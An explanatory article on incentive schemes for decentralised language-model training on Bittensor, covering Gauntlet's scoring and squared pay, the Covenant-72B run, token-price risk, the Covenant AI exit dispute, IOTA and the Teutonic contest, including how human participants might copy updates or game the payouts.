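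Participants therefore get paid even if nobody buys the model. Existing TAO holders bear the cost, because new tokens dilute the value of old ones. Since December 2025 the network has created half a TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day, worth about $1.2 million at March 2026 prices. Investors decide how much of this each subnet receives by buying and selling the subnet's own token with TAO. A subnet gets a larger share when more money flows into its token than out.

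Validators take the place of the server. Each one deposits tokens as a *stake*, which it can lose for dishonest scoring, and a larger stake gives its scores more weight. The network also limits outliers. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and want to give a participant 10%, 12% and 60% of the pay. The stake-weighted median is 12%, so the network cuts the 60% to 12% before averaging the three by stake. The participant gets about 11% instead of 23%.

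Validators can free-ride as well. A good evaluation system is expensive to build, and a validator that copies the others' scores still collects its share. Bittensor warns in its documentation that copying keeps bad miners in a subnet longer and slows recognition of good new ones. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, proposes that validators commit to sealed scores and reveal them only after an interval, so that copiers have to use old scores. This hurts copiers only if the miners' performance changes noticeably in the meantime.

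### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scheme that pays strangers to train one language model together. It ran on Subnet 3 in the Templar project. In each round, participants train the current model, compress their updates and upload them to cloud storage that everyone can read.

The training data are public web text, so a validator can test any update itself. This avoids the hardest problem in a hospital federation, which is measuring contributions when nobody is allowed to see the records. Participants supply computing power but no data, so Gauntlet provides no evidence on how to pay for private or unusual data.

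#### The drop in loss

The main score is the amount by which one update improves the model's predictions:

loss score = loss of the current model − loss after a small step in the direction of the update

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word in a random sample of the training text. If the update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

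The validator tests each update separately, as if its sender were the first participant to join. If one participant copied another's update, both would therefore earn the full score instead of sharing the credit.

#### Ratings

A participant's loss score can change a lot from one round to the next even if the participant trains the same way, and the validator has time to test only a few participants in each round. But Lidin and colleagues noticed that within a round, participants that had processed more data usually scored better. The validator therefore ranks the participants it tested in each round and uses the rankings to update their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players of multiplayer games.

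In a simulation, a participant that trained on 800,000 text tokens (words or parts of words) per round clearly outscored one that trained on 400,000. A participant whose model was three rounds out of date soon fell behind.

#### Assigned data

Updates are visible to everyone, so a participant can copy one and post it before the round closes. A participant can also register twice and send the same update from both accounts. To discourage both, the validator assigns each participant its own slice of the training text in every round, then measures how much the update improves the model on that slice and on random text. If the participant trained on its slice, the improvement should usually be larger there. The validator records +1 if it is larger and −1 if it isn't, and keeps a running average, μ, of these scores.

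If an honest participant passes this comparison 80% of the time, its average settles around 0.6. A copied update has no advantage on the copier's own slice, so the copier passes about half the time and averages zero. The validator multiplies each rating by μ, which reduces the copier's rating to almost zero.

Unlike a discount for similar data, this test doesn't penalise two honest participants whose updates happen to be similar. It would not catch someone who trained one update on the data slices assigned to two accounts and submitted it from both. It works only because the validator hands out the data, which no server can do with hospital patients' records.

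#### Synchronisation

An update helps only if the participant computed it from the current model. Participants therefore also send two numbers from each block of their model's parameters. The validator compares these with its own copy to estimate how many steps behind the participant is. If the participant is more than about three steps behind, or its update arrives late or in the wrong format, the validator multiplies its μ by 0.75. Five failures in a row reduce μ to less than a quarter of its earlier value. These checks take little compute, so the validator can run them on many more participants than it can test for loss.

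### Squared pay

The final score is the rating times μ. Gauntlet then divides the money by this formula:

share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of (score − lowest score)² over all participants

If the scores are 3, 2 and 1, subtracting the lowest gives 2, 1 and 0, and squaring those gives 4, 1 and 0. The table compares the result with proportional pay. The last column adds a fourth account that does nothing useful and scores 0.

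| Score | Proportional pay | Gauntlet | Gauntlet with a useless fourth account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 7% |

Lidin and colleagues chose the square to increase competition and to get someone with ten GPUs (the processors that train models) to run one strong account rather than ten weak ones. Suppose each weak account would score 1 point above the lowest score, and the squares of everyone else's margins above the lowest add up to 100. The ten accounts would together get 10/110 of the money, or 9%. One account that scored 10 points above the lowest would get 100/200, or 50%.

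But ten times the computing power may not give ten times the score, because the rating depends on rank. If the combined account scored only 3 points above the lowest, it would get 9/109, or about 8%, and splitting would earn slightly more. Combining ten accounts earns more only if it multiplies the score by more than √10, or about 3.2.

Subtracting the lowest score also means that the lowest-scoring participant gets nothing, however useful its work. In the table, the participant with a score of 2 could raise its pay from 20% to 29% by opening a useless account to take the lowest score, if registration is cheap. In a large open network, some participant probably scores near zero already, so the trick would gain little.

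The validator adds updates to the model only from a fixed number of the highest-scoring participants, and gives those updates equal weight. Participants just below the cutoff can still earn money, so replacements are ready if a top participant drops out. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single bad update could do damage before its sender's score falls. They scale all updates to the same length so that nobody can dominate the average with a very large one.

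### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The first Gauntlet run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval. The validators tested five participants per round, and the 15 best updates were combined into the model. Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two other models. One was trained in the ordinary way, using 15 workers that each processed 400,000 text tokens per round. The other was an earlier model trained with the same compression method on different text.

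| Model | Text tokens | HellaSwag (plausible endings) | PIQA (everyday physics) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion | 51.0% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary training | 120 billion | 51.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% |
| Earlier model (DeMo) | 100 billion | 48.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in ordinary training. Lidin and colleagues infer that the payments led participants to process more data than the default script specified, or to tune their training better. This is plausible, but nobody could measure how much data each participant used. If the total was at the top of the estimated range, the paid participants needed two thirds more text to reach the same scores. There was also no second run with equal pay for everyone, so the results don't show how much the squared rule contributed.

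### Covenant-72B

The same team, by then named Covenant AI, used Gauntlet again for a model 60 times as large. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed to training it on about 1.1 trillion text tokens over ordinary internet connections. In each round, participants trained on their own for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146.

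| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Both comparison models were trained in conventional data centres, and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Even so, Covenant-72B shows that strangers working for pay can train a large model of reasonable quality.

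On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the run used 16.9 of those updates. Gauntlet rejected some submissions for suspected copying and others for weak work, and it never combined more than 20 updates per round, so the gap doesn't measure cheating. At one point participation was lower than planned, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target.

Joining required no permission, but it was expensive. Templar Research, which built the run, told participants in its newsletter, *Checkpoint One*, that they needed at least eight B200 GPUs to be competitive. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost at about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and argues that almost nobody could take part. Cruz belongs to Macrocosmos, which is building a rival system, but the argument is sound. With about 20 well-equipped operators, the run was much closer to a cross-silo federation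 than to a network of phones.

Most of what is known about these runs comes from the teams that built them, and a subnet's owner earns 18% of its new tokens. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and check its test scores, but outsiders have a much harder time checking the claims about how participants behaved.

### Pay in a token whose price moves

Participants pay for their hardware in ordinary money and earn tokens. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that during the Covenant run, the Templar subnet *burned* (destroyed) half of the miners' tokens instead of paying them out. Afterwards it burned 95% and gave the rest to the winner of a contest for the most efficient training code, who earned about $5,000 a day. If the subnet detected gaming, it burned all of the miners' tokens.

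If $5,000 was 5% of the miners' share, the whole share was worth about $100,000 a day. Half of that would have covered the roughly $29,000 a day that 24 participants needed for hardware. But the tokens may have had a very different value during the run, and we can't tell from an average whether participants near the bottom of a squared pay scale covered their costs.

A token's price can change faster than a participant can react. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, and TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). A participant that earned 4 TAO a day and spent $1,200 a day on hardware would have gone from a daily profit of $152 to a daily loss of $60 with the same work and score. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* reports that Templar's token fell 57.5%.

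Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said the company was leaving Bittensor because its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, secretly controlled a network he presented as decentralised. Dare accused Steeves of suspending the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets and of selling tokens to pressure the company. Steeves denied that he could suspend anyone's tokens, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports. He admitted selling some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets, which he said were not running and were burning nearly all of the miners' pay. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves did not answer the charge that he controls the network's upgrades.

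Even on Steeves's account, the dispute exposes a gap in the scheme. Gauntlet determines how participants divide the money, but the total depends on trading in the subnet's token, so a large holder can lower everyone's pay by selling, without changing any scores. Events outside Bittensor can also affect pay. TAO fell 10.9% in one day in November 2026, and Brooks (2026), in *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*, attributes the fall to investors retreating from cryptocurrencies in general.

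### Winner takes all, or a fixed rate for each piece of work

Squared pay lies between two simpler rules, and Bittensor subnets have tried both.

On Subnet 9, participants at first trained complete models separately, and the best model won all the rewards. *Incentives Are All You Need*, a paper by the subnet's builders, reports that these models could beat comparable ones such as GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B. But Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that the rule encouraged participants to hoard their models. This was probably because publishing an improvement helped rivals overtake them, and second place earned nothing.

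IOTA, the system that Macrocosmos built to replace this contest, trains a single model. It splits the model's layers among the participants, so each needs to hold only some of them. Participants earn a fixed score for each completed *backward pass*, the step that calculates how the parameters should change. Validators check the work by monitoring a randomly chosen participant without alerting it, repeating part of its training and comparing the results.

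With a fixed rate, ten GPUs earn the same in one account as in ten, so participants gain nothing by splitting or combining accounts. However, they have to follow the prescribed method closely enough for a validator to reproduce it. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves participants no room to invent better training methods, which Gauntlet would reward.

IOTA's designers also proposed a method inspired by the Shapley value, but left it out of the first release. The method sends each piece of training text along a random route through the participants and records the loss at the end. A participant whose routes regularly end in high losses is probably sending bad results. In a toy simulation with five layers of five participants, the saboteurs stood out clearly. Honest participants in the same layers as the saboteurs looked better than they should have, because text that passed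 through them had avoided the saboteur in their layer.

The first open run, in June 2025, aimed to train a 15-billion-parameter model. It "fell over almost immediately", Cruz writes, because of overload and attacks by participants. The team then spent months on smaller controlled experiments. In 2026 it trained a 100-billion-parameter model for about two days on 48 rented GPUs in five American data centres. Strangers could not join that run, so it tested the engineering but not the payments.

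Subnet 3 went back to a winner-takes-all scheme. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reports that Steeves rebuilt it as Teutonic four days after Covenant AI left. The best model becomes "king", and its owner collects all of the subnet's rewards until somebody beats it. Challengers may use any hardware, data or training method. TAO Daily argues that everyone needed the same hardware under Templar, so the contest depended on who had the most computing time.

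Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the rules of the contest that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Participants started from the current winning model, called the king, and tried to improve it. The evaluator tested both models on the same passages, which it chose only after the challenger submitted. A challenger won only if a statistical test showed, at a significance level of 0.001, that its average loss was more than 0.0015 lower than the king's. A copy of the king with trivial changes would therefore fail. Of the 2,163 duels, 203 produced a new king, and the other challenges earned nothing. A reign lasted about eight hours on average.

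The best model has 8.6 billion parameters, less than an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but beat it on ten of eleven benchmarks, averaging 62.3% to Covenant-72B's 57.6%. The gap can't be attributed to the payment rule alone, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. Dendrite Holdings has not named the 12 datasets used in the contest or documented whether the training data contained benchmark questions. But the contest paid for a lower loss on ordinary text, so participants had little reason to add such questions deliberately.

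The new contest makes hoarding harder, but participants still have a reason to do it. Each king has to publish its model, and rivals can build on it immediately. But a participant that has found a way to lower the loss by 0.006 could publish a model that lowers it by only 0.002, wait for a rival to beat it, and then use the rest of the improvement to win again.
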